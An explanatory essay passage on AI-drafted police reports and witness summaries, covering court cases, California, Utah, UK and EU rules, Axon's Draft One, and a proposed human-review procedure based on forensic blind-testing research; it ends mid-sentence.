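In November 2025, federal judge Sara Ellis issued an opinion in *Chicago Headline Club v. Noem* explaining why she had restricted the force that immigration agents in Chicago could use against protesters and journalists. She compared what agents had written with their body-camera footage and found that the two often disagreed. One recording showed an agent giving ChatGPT a brief description of an encounter and several images, and asking it to write the narrative for a report.

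Ellis wrote in a footnote that if agents used ChatGPT for their use-of-force reports, this further undermined their credibility and might explain why the reports didn't match the footage. She did not find that ChatGPT had caused any particular error, and agents can also write inaccurate reports without it. But the method she described would likely produce errors. A model that receives one sentence and a few pictures lacks information about who moved first or what anyone shouted, so it has to leave those details out or make them up.

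An agent who was present could in principle correct such a draft from memory. But the report has to justify that agent's own use of force, so the agent has little incentive to correct a fluent account that makes the force sound reasonable. The footage let the judge check the account without relying on the agent. It also revealed the use of ChatGPT, which the finished report might never have disclosed.

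A federal appeals court suspended Ellis's order that November because it considered the order too broad. The suspension did not depend on the footnote, so the court neither confirmed nor rejected her remarks about ChatGPT. Those remarks are one judge's assessment of the agents' credibility and don't set a rule on AI-written reports.

### When the author is the person to check

The IOPC is investigating a different problem in Derbyshire, where a detective allegedly used AI to produce evidential material. The IOPC has not publicly confirmed the allegation.

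If an officer did misuse a model in this way, the usual safeguard, review by the author, would fail. It protects against errors that the author doesn't know about and would want to fix. An officer who asks a model to write a statement that no witness gave already knows that the statement has no basis. Rereading it reveals nothing new, and the officer's signature shows only that the officer was willing to sign. More training and better source links wouldn't help either, since the officer can ignore both.

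The same applies to less serious misuse. Suppose the warehouse investigator is short of time and enters the employee's interview into a tool that the force has banned for case data. Even if the draft is accurate and the investigator checks every claim, the investigator has still broken the rule, and the finished statement will look the same as one written by hand.

To catch misuse by the author, a force needs a second person to check the text against evidence the author doesn't control. That evidence could be the interview recording or the witness for an invented statement, or the computer's activity log for the use of a banned tool. A supervisor who reads only the finished statement would probably approve it, just as they would approve the invented driver.

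### Who caught each error

Derbyshire is missing from the comparison below, because nobody has established that there was an error.

| Case and tool | Error | Who reviewed the text first | Who found the error, and how | When | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| West Midlands, Copilot | A match that never took place | A commander and senior officers | Lord Mann, from knowledge of football; the force also conceded it after a belated check | After the force had submitted the report | Apology, inquiries, conduct investigations |
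| Australia, Draft One | Threats that the woman had denied | The officer testing the tool | The same officer, from body-camera footage | During a test on a past case | None known for a live case |
| Heber City, Draft One | An officer who became a frog | The officer editing the draft | The same officer, because it was absurd | Before submission | The officer corrected the draft |
| Chicago, ChatGPT | Reports that didn't match footage; ChatGPT's part unproven | Not established | Judge Ellis, from body-camera footage | During a lawsuit | Damage to the agents' credibility |

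In the Australian and Chicago cases, someone found the problem by watching the footage. In the West Midlands case, a reader already knew the relevant facts. Only the frog error was obvious from the draft alone. No supervisor in these cases caught a plausible error by reading only the text.

The West Midlands case also shows that a document can pass through several layers of approval with very little checking. The commander, the senior officers and the Safety Advisory Group could each assume that somebody else had checked the facts. If a second reviewer signs a document without checking it, the errors remain.

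### What published cases leave out

These cases can't show how often review fails, because somebody eventually found the error in each one. If nobody noticed a false threat in a signed report that led to a guilty plea, no newspaper would have covered it.

This also distorts the picture of which errors are common. Suppose that police reports contain 100 absurd errors and 100 plausible ones, and that people eventually notice 90 of the absurd errors and 5 of the plausible ones. Even if the news reported every noticed error, about 95% of the reported errors would be absurd. Readers would conclude that language models mostly make absurd mistakes that any officer could spot, although half of the errors were plausible and nearly all of those were still in the files.

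Successful reviews are also missing from the published cases. An officer who deletes an invented sentence and submits a correct report has no reason to tell a journalist. The frog became news because it was funny, and the Australian error because a broadcaster was reporting on the tool. Ordinary corrections leave little trace, especially if the software discards the original draft. Because published cases omit both the errors officers quietly fix and the errors nobody finds, a count of them can't show what share of errors reviewers catch, or even whether that share is high or low.

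Publicity also affects who appears to catch errors. The West Midlands report concerned a decision that the prime minister had publicly called wrong. A newspaper obtained the report, MPs questioned the chief constable twice, and inspectors collected about 200 documents and interviewed 20 people. The statement about the warehouse van will never receive that kind of attention. Outsiders rarely look for such errors, so this case doesn't show that they will find what the police miss.

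Cooke's inspection partly avoids the selection effect within a single document. The West Ham match attracted attention because it was so easy to disprove, but the inspectors then examined other claims and found several that were harder to disprove and more damaging to the people they described. To learn how common such errors are, someone would have to examine a random sample of signed reports in the same way, including reports that nobody has complained about.

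## Laws and police policies that require human review

Laws and police policies largely determine whether a force keeps the footage, drafts and signed reports that an auditor would need. California and Utah have laws on AI-written police reports. England and Wales rely on police policy and general disclosure law, and the European Union has rules on human oversight that do not yet apply.

| Rule | What the reviewer must do | Record the force must keep | Who could test the review |
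|---|---|---|---|
| California | Sign that they reviewed the report and that its facts are true | First draft, name of the user, footage behind the draft | Anyone who obtains the draft and the footage |
| Utah | Certify that they read and reviewed the report for accuracy | The report, with its disclaimer and certification | Nobody, from these records alone |
| England and Wales | "Check everything", under force policies | Draft statements that differ from the final version | The defence, if the draft reaches it |
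| EU, from December 2027 | Understand the system's limits, watch for automation bias, override it when necessary | Automatic logs of the system's operation | A national regulator |

### California's law and what it leaves out

The California Public Defenders Association sponsored Senate Bill 524, and associations of police chiefs and officers opposed it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 524* (2025), recounts testimony about an AI system in healthcare. An HIV-positive patient had mentioned pine needles in the yard, and the system described the patient as an "intravenous drug user". The committee was concerned that police reports could contain similar unsupported inferences, and that officers who trusted the software would leave them in.

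Under section 13663 of the California Penal Code, every police agency must have a policy requiring AI-assisted reports to name each AI program used and state that AI wrote all or part of the report. The person who prepared the report must sign to verify that they reviewed its contents and that the facts are "true and correct". The agency must keep the first draft for as long as it keeps the report. It must also keep an audit trail that identifies who used the AI and any footage used to produce the draft.

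None of this requires the officer to play the footage, or the agency to record whether the officer did. An earlier version of the bill required the software itself to keep the audit trail. According to the California Legislature's floor analysis, *SB 524*, late amendments narrowed that requirement. The final text does not require a record of who edited the report, although Police1's *San Diego PD prohibits use of AI in report writing* describes the law as requiring one. If an error disappears between the first draft and the signed report, the mandatory records therefore don't show whether the officer or a supervisor removed it.

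The law covers tools that write a report from body-camera or dashboard-camera recordings, and tools that turn an officer's dictation into one. It does not seem to cover a model that summarised Gary's phone messages or searched the gate log. The section also sets no penalty, requires no audits and gives the defence no separate right to see the draft, so a defence lawyer would have to obtain it through the ordinary disclosure rules.

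Under the California Penal Code, a draft is not the officer's statement, which may make honest correction easier. An officer who deletes the driver the AI invented has not changed their own account, although the defence could still use the deleted line to question the tool's reliability.

San Diego's police department avoided the question. In December 2025 it told officers that it authorised no AI tools for writing reports.

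### What happened to Draft One's drafts

When California's legislators were considering the bill, Axon's Draft One, the best-known drafting tool, could not have complied with it. In July 2025 EFF published an investigation, based on police records and Axon's manuals, which found that Draft One did not save the original draft or later versions.

Axon's senior manager for generative AI had already said at a round table on the product that not saving the AI's drafts was "by design", because "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for customers and prosecutors. Another Axon director compared Draft One to a word processor, arguing that nobody expects an officer to save every version of a report. EFF objected that a word-processor draft contains one person's work, while a Draft One report combines text from Axon's system with the officer's changes. In court, an officer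 caught in a false statement could blame the AI, and without the draft the prosecution might be unable to show otherwise.

Police in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that they had no way to list their AI-assisted reports. The sheriff's office in Palm Beach County, Florida, required a disclosure in every AI-assisted report, so it could find more than 3,000 from a four-month period by searching for the words "draft one". A disclosure line is therefore useful for finding these reports, especially since experienced supervisors could not recognise them in the blind trial.

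Axon has since changed the product. Its *AI Era Plan Newsletter* (2025) announced reports that show how many drafts each user generates and submits. The *Draft One User Guide* then announced a setting, due in December 2025, that lets departments save the model's original draft without the officer's later edits. The guide linked the setting to new legislation, but it is off by default.

A California department that turns the setting on could still break the law by accident if it also turns on a second option, which deletes each draft when the department deletes the recording behind it. A department may keep reports for longer than recordings, and Axon warns departments that do so to leave this option off. If a department redacts a report's narrative while partially sealing a case, the software deletes the whole original draft, so the department has to download a copy first to keep it.

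Another edition of Axon's *Draft One User Guide* says that, by default, people in a newly created user role can read transcripts and generate drafts but cannot view the recordings until an administrator allows it. An officer in such a role could sign a report without being able to check it against the footage. Departments can change this setting in a few clicks, and should do so before asking anyone to certify a report.

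### Why a signature needs a saved draft

A signed statement alone doesn't show whether the officer reviewed the AI's draft. Suppose the model invents a driver in the warehouse statement, and an officer plays the recording, deletes the driver and signs. At another station, the model writes an accurate draft and an officer signs it without reading it. Both officers have then signed the same text, though only the first checked it.

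With the first draft, an auditor could see the deleted driver. The auditor would still learn little about the second officer, because an officer who carefully checks an accurate draft also leaves it unchanged. For a single report, a saved draft can sometimes show that the officer corrected something, but it cannot prove that the officer checked everything.

Saved drafts are much more informative when an auditor reviews many reports. Suppose the auditor compares 100 drafts with the footage and finds 80 wrong claims, 20 of which are still in the signed versions. The officers removed the other 60, or 75%. Without the drafts, the auditor would find the same 20 errors but could not tell whether officers had removed 60 others or none, or which of the 20 came from the model and which the officers had added.

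Draft One has other safeguards that leave evidence of what an officer did, but they don't test whether the officer compared the draft with the record. Departments can require officers to change a minimum share of the words, set between 10% and 40%. Axon counts moving or deleting words as a change, so an officer could meet the requirement by rearranging sentences without correcting any errors.

The absurd sentences in some drafts are a similar safeguard. One of Axon's examples describes a spy network of highly trained squirrels. Phoenix is testing Draft One from October to December 2026, and a city councillor told local station ABC15 that every draft contains a deliberate error, which she presented as protection against officers who just tick a box (ABC15's *Phoenix police launch AI pilot program using body-worn camera audio* (2026)). An officer who finds the error has read that sentence but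 may not have opened the footage. Phoenix plans to track measures including overtime, response times and time spent writing, but not the accuracy of the finished reports.

The audit log records when an officer requests a draft, what incident type they entered, and when they sign the acknowledgement. A supervisor can use it to catch an officer who was blocked from using Draft One on one type of incident and then entered another. A department would also need a log of which parts of the recording the officer played as evidence of review, though an officer can play footage without listening to it.

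### Utah, other states and the courts

Utah passed its law before California did and required less. The Utah Legislature's *Law Enforcement Usage of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) took effect in May 2025 and requires agencies to have a policy on generative AI. Any police report or "other law enforcement record" that contains AI-generated content must carry a disclaimer and the author's certification that they have read and reviewed it for accuracy. This covers more than California's law, because an "other law enforcement record" could include a summary of messages or a timeline. But Utah does not require agencies to keep drafts, so the problem of the two identical warehouse statements also arises under its law.

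As introduced, the Utah Legislature's bill *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026) would have required agencies to publish which review settings they used, such as minimum edits and planted errors, and whether employees could turn them off. The Senate passed an amended version by 28 votes to none. The House killed the bill in March by striking its enacting clause, according to FastDemocracy's record of the bill's progress, *Law Enforcement Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2026).

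In July 2026, The Spokesman-Review's *Police use of artificial intelligence grows as rules lag behind* counted "at least two states" with laws on AI in police reports, California and Utah. Other states regulate police AI more generally. CNA (2026), a US research organisation, reports that Texas requires agencies to disclose their AI systems, notify people affected by automated decisions and let them request human review. Colorado requires annual impact assessments and prohibits some uses. The Texas review comes after a decision, and the person who requests it may have a much stronger reason to look for errors than an officer who approves their own report.

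Some prosecutors have set stricter rules than legislators. EFF reports that the prosecutor's office in King County, Washington, does not accept AI-assisted narratives. Connecticut's chief prosecutor imposed a moratorium on AI-written criminal reports while agencies test the software and write policies. Mahony reports in *Conn. officials pause statewide LE usage of AI report-writing software* that public defenders there had proposed a law that would have made police keep every draft, not just the first. An auditor could then see at what stage an error disappeared.

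Judges can also refuse to rely on a signature. In November 2026, court commissioner Daniel Fenzel in Maricopa County, Arizona, reviewed a drink-driving arrest using a report that a trooper had written with Truleo. The report stated that all its facts were "based" on the officer's own account, but that account was not attached. Fenzel wrote that he could not tell which parts the AI had written, found no probable cause and released the suspect. In a second case that month, which involved Draft One, he found probable cause for the lesser charges but gave the evidence limited weight for the same reason. He rejected the felony charge for a reason unrelated to AI, which was that the facts did not support it.

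These decisions came from one commissioner, and police in Gilbert, who made the second arrest, told ABC15 they knew of no other commissioner in the county who had raised the issue (ABC15's *MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*). Still, both reports contained a disclosure, and the Gilbert officer had also acknowledged reviewing the report in detail. Fenzel wanted to know what the AI had contributed, which a reader can't learn from a disclosure line.

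County prosecutors had sent police a longer sample disclaimer that month, in which the officer declares that AI helped only with grammar, organisation, formatting and clarity, and that the officer supplied all the facts. An officer could not truthfully sign this for an ordinary Draft One report, because the model composes the account from the recording. Even where the statement is true, the court would have to take the officer's word for it unless it could see the first draft and the officer's dictation.

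Another California law, SB 574, addresses accuracy more directly. From January 2027, it requires lawyers to take "reasonable steps" to verify AI-generated material and correct what is false. The law firm Dechert notes in *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) that the law does not define reasonable steps. But outsiders can enforce the rule without seeing the draft, because a judge or an opponent can look up citations and courts can impose sanctions for false ones.

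### England and Wales: a pause, a policy and a disclosure duty

By August 2026, police forces in England and Wales had used commercial AI tools for court statements before anyone had fully assessed the tools. Alex Murray, who heads Police.AI, the new national centre for AI in policing, told forces to pause some of these uses. *UK Police Were Found Using AI in Court Statements*, an IBTimes UK article based on Financial Times reporting, quotes him as saying the technology must be accurate "beyond reasonable doubt".

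"Beyond reasonable doubt" is the standard for convicting a defendant, and nobody has translated it into an error rate. Suppose Police.AI decided that at most one claim in 1,000 could be wrong. By the rule of three, it would have to check about 3,000 independent claims and find no errors to be 95% confident that a tool met the limit. At an error rate of one in 1,000, about 4% of statements with 40 claims would still contain an error before review.

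Murray also said that every force has a policy on Microsoft Copilot that amounts to "Check everything that it produces". This sets checking coverage in the earlier formula at 100%, which the supervisor with twelve statements a day could not reach. As Murray describes it, the policy does not specify what officers should check the output against.

In *Why police have been told to pause their use of AI* (Police Professional, 2026), computing lecturer Simon Thorne argues that reading a draft and finding it reasonable is a different safeguard from comparing it with the evidence. He lists questions a defence lawyer could ask, including what information the officer gave the system, what it produced and what somebody later changed. An officer can't answer them by asking the model to explain its output, because the model generates that explanation too, and it may not match how the original answer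 was produced.

General disclosure law requires police to keep part of the record. Under the code of practice for the Criminal Procedure and Investigations Act 1996, they must keep draft witness statements whose content differs from the final version. So if the officer deletes the driver from the warehouse statement, the force must keep the draft. Calder and colleagues conclude that the force must also list it as unused material.

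This duty predates language models, and it depends on police recognizing that they should keep the draft. Axon offers its draft-retention setting only to US agencies, so a British force that adopted Draft One would need another way to save the originals. The duty fails if an officer conceals the use of AI, as a detective in Derbyshire allegedly did, because nobody else knows there is a draft to list.

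### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act (2024) requires the maker of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret, disregard or reverse its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

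Article 14's goal of awareness is modest, since physicians in the Pakistani trial who had 20 hours of training on language models still did worse when the model's advice was wrong. The article is stronger on design, because a police force could demand that a supplier show how an overseer traces a claim to the source record.

Many drafting tools may not be covered. The Act's list of high-risk law-enforcement uses includes evaluating the reliability of evidence, assessing the risk that somebody will offend or become a victim, and profiling people during an investigation. Writing up a witness interview is not on the list, but a tool that also rated the witness's credibility would probably be covered. Even for a listed use, a maker can argue that its system is not high-risk because it performs only a narrow procedural or preparatory task, unless the system profiles people.

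For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd, Article 14 requires two competent people to separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, but no similar rule applies to text. Countries can waive the two-person requirement for police through national law where they consider it disproportionate.

High-risk systems must also keep automatic logs, which the organisation using the system generally has to store for at least six months. A criminal case can easily last longer. The logs mainly record what the system did, so they might not show whether an officer had played the interview recording before approving its summary.

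These duties were to apply from August 2026. Amendments that entered into force in July postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, including those in law enforcement, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. There is therefore no evidence yet of how Article 14 affects police review.

### Can oversight rules make things worse?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, examined 41 such policies and argued that they can do harm. He cited evidence that people cannot reliably do what the policies expect of them. They accept wrong output, and when they override an algorithm, they often do so in the wrong cases. Green argued that the policies nevertheless reassure the public that somebody is in control, so agencies can adopt tools that they could not otherwise justify.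 When something goes wrong, the blame falls on the person who approved the output instead of on the agency that bought the tool or the company that made it.

An officer who signs a Draft One report without access to the footage closely fits this description. The department can point to the signature, and in Axon's default acknowledgement the officer declares that they are willing to testify to the report's accuracy.

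Before an agency could use an algorithm, Green would require the agency to show that the algorithm suits the decision and to present evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan.

A human reviewer can be useful without catching many errors. *Humans in the Loop* (Crootof, Kaminski and Price, 2023) distinguishes several roles for the human, including correcting mistakes and taking responsibility for the outcome. A court can question an officer about a report, but it can't question a model. This is a good reason to keep requiring the officer's signature, though it doesn't help a defendant who pleads guilty before anyone questions the officer.

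Laux (2023) accepts that overseers are fallible and draws a different conclusion in *Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence*. He argues that democracies limit officials' powers, make them justify decisions and have others check them, rather than trusting them to be reliable. Institutions could do the same with people who oversee AI. In a police force, someone outside the officer's team might regularly compare a sample of signed reports with the drafts and the footage. Laux and Green are fairly close here, since both want institutions to stop depending on one person's vigilance.

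Much of Green's evidence also concerned predictions, such as whether a defendant would reoffend, which overseers can't verify when reviewing them. An officer who has the recording and enough time can check a police draft against it. Green's first premise is therefore weaker for fabrications and distortions than for omissions and unsupported inferences.

The pauses in England and Wales and in Connecticut come closest to Green's proposal, because they put assessment before use. But if the authorities measure only the software's accuracy, the pauses will not meet his test, because the authorities will still be assuming that officers catch the remaining errors. To test that assumption, they would need to plant errors in drafts and measure how many officers catch under normal time pressure.

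## A review procedure and the evidence for each step

The procedure below tells officers what to compare a draft with, in what order, and when to stop, which an instruction to "check everything" doesn't do. It is written for an invented case in which police investigating a warehouse theft have 12,000 messages from the phones of Gary and three colleagues. A search tool returns 300 of them, and a model drafts a summary with 40 claims about who had Gary's keys.

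| Step | Minutes | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record the question and the search | 10 | Reasoned only |
| 2. Read the messages from the night of the theft and note what they show, before opening the draft | 25 | Tested elsewhere, with mixed results |
| 3. Split the draft into claims with source links | 10 | Tested elsewhere |
| 4. Check every serious claim and a random sample of the rest | 50 | Reasoned only |
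| 5. Read a random sample of the messages the search did not return | 30 | Tested elsewhere |
| 6. Have a second person check the serious claims without seeing the first result | 40 | Tested elsewhere |
| 7. Save the draft, the edits and the log | 5 | Reasoned only |
| 8. Discard the draft if it has too many errors | Limit set in advance | Reasoned only |

The total is 170 minutes. The times are assumptions, and a force would have to replace them with its own.

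"Tested elsewhere" means that researchers in another field have measured the effect of the step or of something close to it. "Reasoned only" means that the step rests on argument. None of the eight steps qualifies for a third grade, "tested in investigations", which would require someone to have measured whether the step reduces errors in investigators' finished work. Researchers in other fields, such as medical transcription, may have tested some of the steps graded "reasoned only".

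### Recording the search and sampling what it missed

Before running the search, the investigator writes down a neutral question, such as "Who had Gary's keys on Friday night?" The investigator also records the search terms, the date range, the tool's name and version, and the number of messages it returned. The record should list anything the tool couldn't read, such as photographs and voice notes, so that somebody can open them separately.

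The search left out 11,700 messages. At ten messages a minute, an officer can read a random sample of 300 of them in half an hour. If none is relevant, the officer can be 95% confident that the search missed no more than about 115 relevant messages. That is weak reassurance when a single message may name the person who borrowed the keys. To lower the limit to 12, the officer would have to read about 2,600 messages, taking more than four hours. The sample is therefore mainly useful for detecting a search that has gone badly wrong. If it contains a relevant message, the officer should change the search, run it again and draw a new sample.

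In step 2, the investigator reads every message sent on the night of the theft, whether or not the search returned it, which covers some of what the sample can't. Suppose Gary wrote, "lad from the gym's got them till Sunday". A search for "keys" could miss this message, but a person reading in order would see that it answers a question about the keys two lines earlier.

### Choosing which claims to check

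Software can split the draft into claims and attach source links. A person uses the ten minutes in step 3 to check that the split didn't drop any conclusions. Good links matter because people check claims when checking is easy. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites five experiments, with a total of 731 participants, in which a model's explanations reduced over-reliance only when verifying the answer took less effort than doing the task alone.

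The reviewer then marks the serious claims, meaning those that could affect a charge or a warrant or that are about a named person. Suppose there are 22. They include "Gary lent his keys on Friday" and "Gary asked for the keys back at 20:15", but not "The group chat had nine members". The claim that Gary asked for the keys back may help him, and an investigator who suspects him may well think it unimportant, so the definition has to include claims that point away from the suspect.

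Forensic Focus' *Managing GenAI Risk In Police Investigations*, an advice article for practitioners, sorts uses of AI similarly. It rates grammar as low risk, administrative summaries as medium, and anything factual that could enter evidence as high. The whole warehouse summary would be high risk on that scale, so a force can use the scale to decide which documents need the procedure but not which claims to check first.

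The reviewer checks six of the 18 remaining claims. Software should pick them at random, since a busy person will tend to pick the ones that are easiest to look up. These claims need checking because a false claim can stay in a report when nobody thinks it matters, as the invented West Ham match did in the West Midlands report. Even if all six are correct, the reviewer learns little about a single draft, because the error rate among similar claims could still be nearly 40%. But 50 such drafts give the force 300 randomly chosen claims, and if all of them are correct, the upper limit on the error rate falls to 1%.

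For each of the 28 claims, the reviewer opens the message and reads the conversation around it. At 90 seconds per claim, this takes 42 minutes, and corrections take another eight. If 5% of claims are wrong and the reviewer recognises 80% of the errors they check, about 0.9 errors remain on average, with 0.2 among the serious claims and 0.7 among the others. The reviewer saves time by accepting more errors in minor claims.

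### Forming a view before reading the draft

An examiner who looks at a suspect's fingerprint and then at a smudged print from the crime scene may start to find matching features in the smudge. Forensic scientists have developed a method called sequential unmasking to control what the examiner sees first. The examiner studies the crime-scene evidence alone and records its features before seeing anything from the suspect. The method goes back to a 2008 letter about DNA analysis, reproduced in *Sequential Unmasking*. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the method also limits how far the examiner may later revise that first analysis, and the examiner documents any change.

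*Linear Sequential Unmasking–Expanded (LSU-E)* (Dror and Kukucka, 2021) extended the method to expert decisions in general. Experts start with the evidence and then see other information in a set order. According to *Evaluating the validity of testimony*, the information that is most relevant, most objective and least likely to bias the expert should come first. *Biased and Biasing* applies this to detectives and prosecutors, who should watch camera footage before they read what an eyewitness said. By the same reasoning, the warehouse investigator should read Gary's messages before reading a model's account of them.

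There is good evidence for the problem that sequential unmasking addresses. *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* describes how fingerprint examiners who had judged that two prints matched were likely to change their minds when led to believe the prints came from a known false match. It also cites a review that found confirmation bias in 29 studies across 14 forensic disciplines.

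There is less evidence for the remedy. *Biased and Biasing* reports that the FBI's laboratory moved towards this approach partly because of criticism after it wrongly linked a fingerprint to Brandon Mayfield, an American lawyer, in the investigation of the 2004 Madrid train bombings. But adopting a method doesn't show that it reduces errors. When CSAFE, a US research centre for forensic statistics, publicised a worksheet for the method, its developers were still looking for laboratories to test it.

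Researchers have tested a similar idea, called cognitive forcing, on people who use AI. *Show me the evidence* (2026) describes a version in which a person sees the same material as the system and has to make their own prediction before the system's answer appears. *AI Watchdog* reports that in one-off decisions such methods reduced automation bias more reliably than explanations did. But it also cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence, and all three forcing methods tested failed to reduce bias from the AI's recommendations, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking.

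Users may also resist. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) reports that the forcing methods that most reduced over-reliance were often the ones people found frustrating or cumbersome. An officer with six drafts waiting could easily write one vague line in the notes box and then open the draft.

A shopping experiment comes closer to the task of reading a summary. In *First Impressions* (Wang, Goyal and colleagues, 2026), 278 people rated four products. Participants first saw the seller's description. Half then read an AI summary of customer reviews followed by four actual reviews, and the other half read the reviews first. Everyone rated the product again after each stage. The researchers had edited the summaries to be clearly positive or negative, so some contradicted the reviews.

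The summary moved people's attitudes towards its verdict by about 0.9 points on a five-point scale when it came before the reviews, and by about 0.4 points when it came after them. The reviews had about the same influence in either position. Participants said they found the reviews more helpful, and many underestimated how much the summaries had affected them, so an officer's belief that a draft hasn't influenced them is weak evidence that it hasn't.

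All the participants had committed to a rating, based on the seller's description, before they saw a summary. This did not protect the people who read the summary next. The summary had less influence on people who had also read the reviews. In step 2, an investigator who only writes "I think Gary was involved" before opening the draft may therefore gain nothing, and may become more attached to the theory. The notes should instead record what the messages show, with times, and what they leave unclear. As in sequential unmasking, the investigator should add later changes with a date and leave the first version in place.

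The experiment by Wang and colleagues concerned opinions about dog leashes, which have no right answer, and it did not measure whether people noticed mistakes in the summaries. It supports reading the source record first but doesn't show how many more errors an investigator would catch by doing so.

### A second check that is independent

In step 6, a second officer checks the same 22 serious claims, using the model's original draft and the source links but not the first reviewer's corrections. The officer marks each claim as right, wrong or unsupported, which takes 33 minutes. The two reviewers then spend seven minutes comparing their marks and open the messages together wherever they disagree.

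In forensic laboratories, a second examiner often verifies the first one's conclusion. Scurich and Albright (2026), in *Assessing the foundations of forensic identification evidence*, argue that a second examiner who knows the first result tends to reinforce errors rather than catch them. They cite firearms casework in Europe in which the odds of disagreement were five times higher when the second examiner had not seen the first conclusion.

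When two examiners disagree, either may be wrong, but both have a reason to look again. Two officers lose that opportunity if they agree only because one has seen the other's ticks, and anyone who sees both signatures on the file may assume they checked independently.

The Houston Forensic Science Center has used both methods. Hundl, Neuman and colleagues (2019), in *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory*, explain that a second firearms examiner could normally see the first one's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hid them for a blind verification. A manager reviewed both sets of conclusions, and the examiners then discussed them. Of 40 blind verifications, eight led to a consultation. If drafts like the warehouse one produced disagreements at a similar rate, seven minutes might not be enough to resolve them all.

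These results come from criminal casework, so they are more relevant than most of the medical evidence, but comparing marks on bullets is very different from comparing sentences with messages. Scurich and Albright call for research on how well blind verification works. In visual search, studies of pairs of searchers conflict. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) cites one study in which a second searcher reduced misses of rare targets and another in which it did not.

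The second check would cut the expected number of errors among the serious claims from about 0.2 to 0.04 if the two officers' mistakes were unrelated, but both officers may misread the same slang. Someone from another team is less likely to share the investigator's theory about Gary, though they may need a colleague of his to explain what he meant by "the big fella".

### Planted errors in daily use

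A force that follows the first six steps still doesn't know how many errors its reviewers catch. Airports have the same problem with weapons in luggage, which are rare. Many deal with it by adding pre-recorded images of guns, knives and bombs to the X-rays of some bags. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, report that many countries require this. A screener who spots a false image learns at once that it was a test. Becker and colleagues add that screeners whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take further training.

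Becker and colleagues also tested whether known targets make people better at finding real ones. In their first experiment, 102 students looked for a letter T among shapes resembling an L, and 10% of the 250 ordinary trials contained a T. Students found more of these rare targets when the researchers mixed in 50 extra trials and showed the answer after each extra trial. False alarms did not increase. In a later version with eye tracking, students found 76% of the real targets with the extra trials and 68% without them.

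The benefit depended on similarity. In another experiment, students looked for both a T and an O. When every extra trial contained the same letter, they got better at finding that letter but not the other. Even if the benefit carries over from letters to text, a reviewer who has practiced finding many wrong times might not get better at noticing a wrong speaker.

Axon's optional safeguard for Draft One plants errors unlike those a model is likely to make. For example, it adds sentences about a suspect whose fate depends on rock-paper-scissors or a criminal's hideout inside a painting. They appear when the officer inserts the draft into the report, and the officer can't submit or copy the text until all of them are gone.

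An officer needs only common sense to spot an absurd sentence like the one about the hideout in the painting. The officer has to open the message to find out that Gary asked for the keys at 20:15 and not at 21:15, and absurd sentences can't test whether anyone has done that. They also aren't a strict test of reading, because an officer who skips the draft gets an error message and can then go back and look for the absurd sentence.

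Departments don't seem to like the feature. According to ACLU (2024), Axon's chief executive conceded it was getting "not-great feedback". The technology site Techdirt reports that he said most agencies choose not to turn it on.

Easy tests have misled forensic scientists too. Scurich and Albright examine a 2023 test in which firearms examiners compared four bullets with samples from a known gun that had fired none of them. One bullet came from a different type of firearm, and 98% of the examiners correctly ruled it out. For the other three, 19% of their answers were false matches. A laboratory that had tested its examiners with only the easy bullet would have concluded that they almost never made mistakes.

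A useful planted error would be plausible, such as a lost "not", a message attributed to the wrong phone, a time that is off by an hour, or the omission of a message that clears somebody. But reviewers will miss some plausible errors, and in a real case the police would then have put their own false claim into evidence. Software could remove the remaining planted errors after review, but one failure could wreck a prosecution. Axon's absurd sentences are at least unlikely to deceive anyone if one is left in.

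The Houston laboratory avoided this danger by inventing whole cases. Its quality division, which is separate from the sections that analyse evidence, made up names, addresses and offences. It bought blood with known alcohol levels, used staff members' fingerprints under false names, and submitted everything in ordinary police packaging. Hundl and colleagues report that the division submitted 973 such samples between 2015 and 2018. Analysts completed 901 and recognised only 51 as tests.

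The disguise matters because people may work more carefully when they know someone is testing them. *Blind testing in firearms* warns that open tests may inflate accuracy rates for this reason. In a 1977 study that Hundl and colleagues cite, laboratories made more false-positive and false-negative errors with disguised samples than with declared ones.

A police force could copy this method by putting an invented set of messages and a flawed draft into a reviewer's normal queue, then withdrawing the case before anyone acted on it. One mock case a month with four planted errors would test each reviewer on 48 errors a year. A reviewer who caught 38 of them would have a true catch rate between about 65% and 90%. That is precise enough to identify someone who hardly checks, but not to rank two careful reviewers.

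Monthly mock cases would probably do little to improve reviewers' attention. In the first experiment by Becker and colleagues, one in six trials was an extra trial. At that rate, a 40-claim draft would need eight planted errors, and few supervisors would have time to remove them. A force should therefore use monthly mock cases to measure detection and should not assume that they improve it.

### Keeping the record and discarding bad drafts

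Forensic Focus advises police to save prompts, drafts and outputs with timestamps, case numbers and user names. For the warehouse summary, the force should also keep both reviewers' marks, because these show who caught each error. Axon's setting for saving drafts saves neither the officer's edits nor the absurd sentences, which the software adds later. Recording the edits is technically feasible, since Axon's *FAQ* (2025) describes software that compares drafts with submitted reports and summarises the edits.

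Draft One has a Discard button, and Axon's guide advises officers to use it if they think revising the draft would take longer than writing the report themselves. The criterion is time, so an officer who doesn't look for errors will find the draft quick to revise and will keep it, however many errors it contains.

The force should instead choose an error limit before the review starts, because an officer who has already spent 40 minutes on a draft has a reason not to reject it. Suppose the limit for the warehouse summary is four errors among the 28 checked claims. If reviewers recognise 80% of the errors they check, the two most obvious limits would work as follows.

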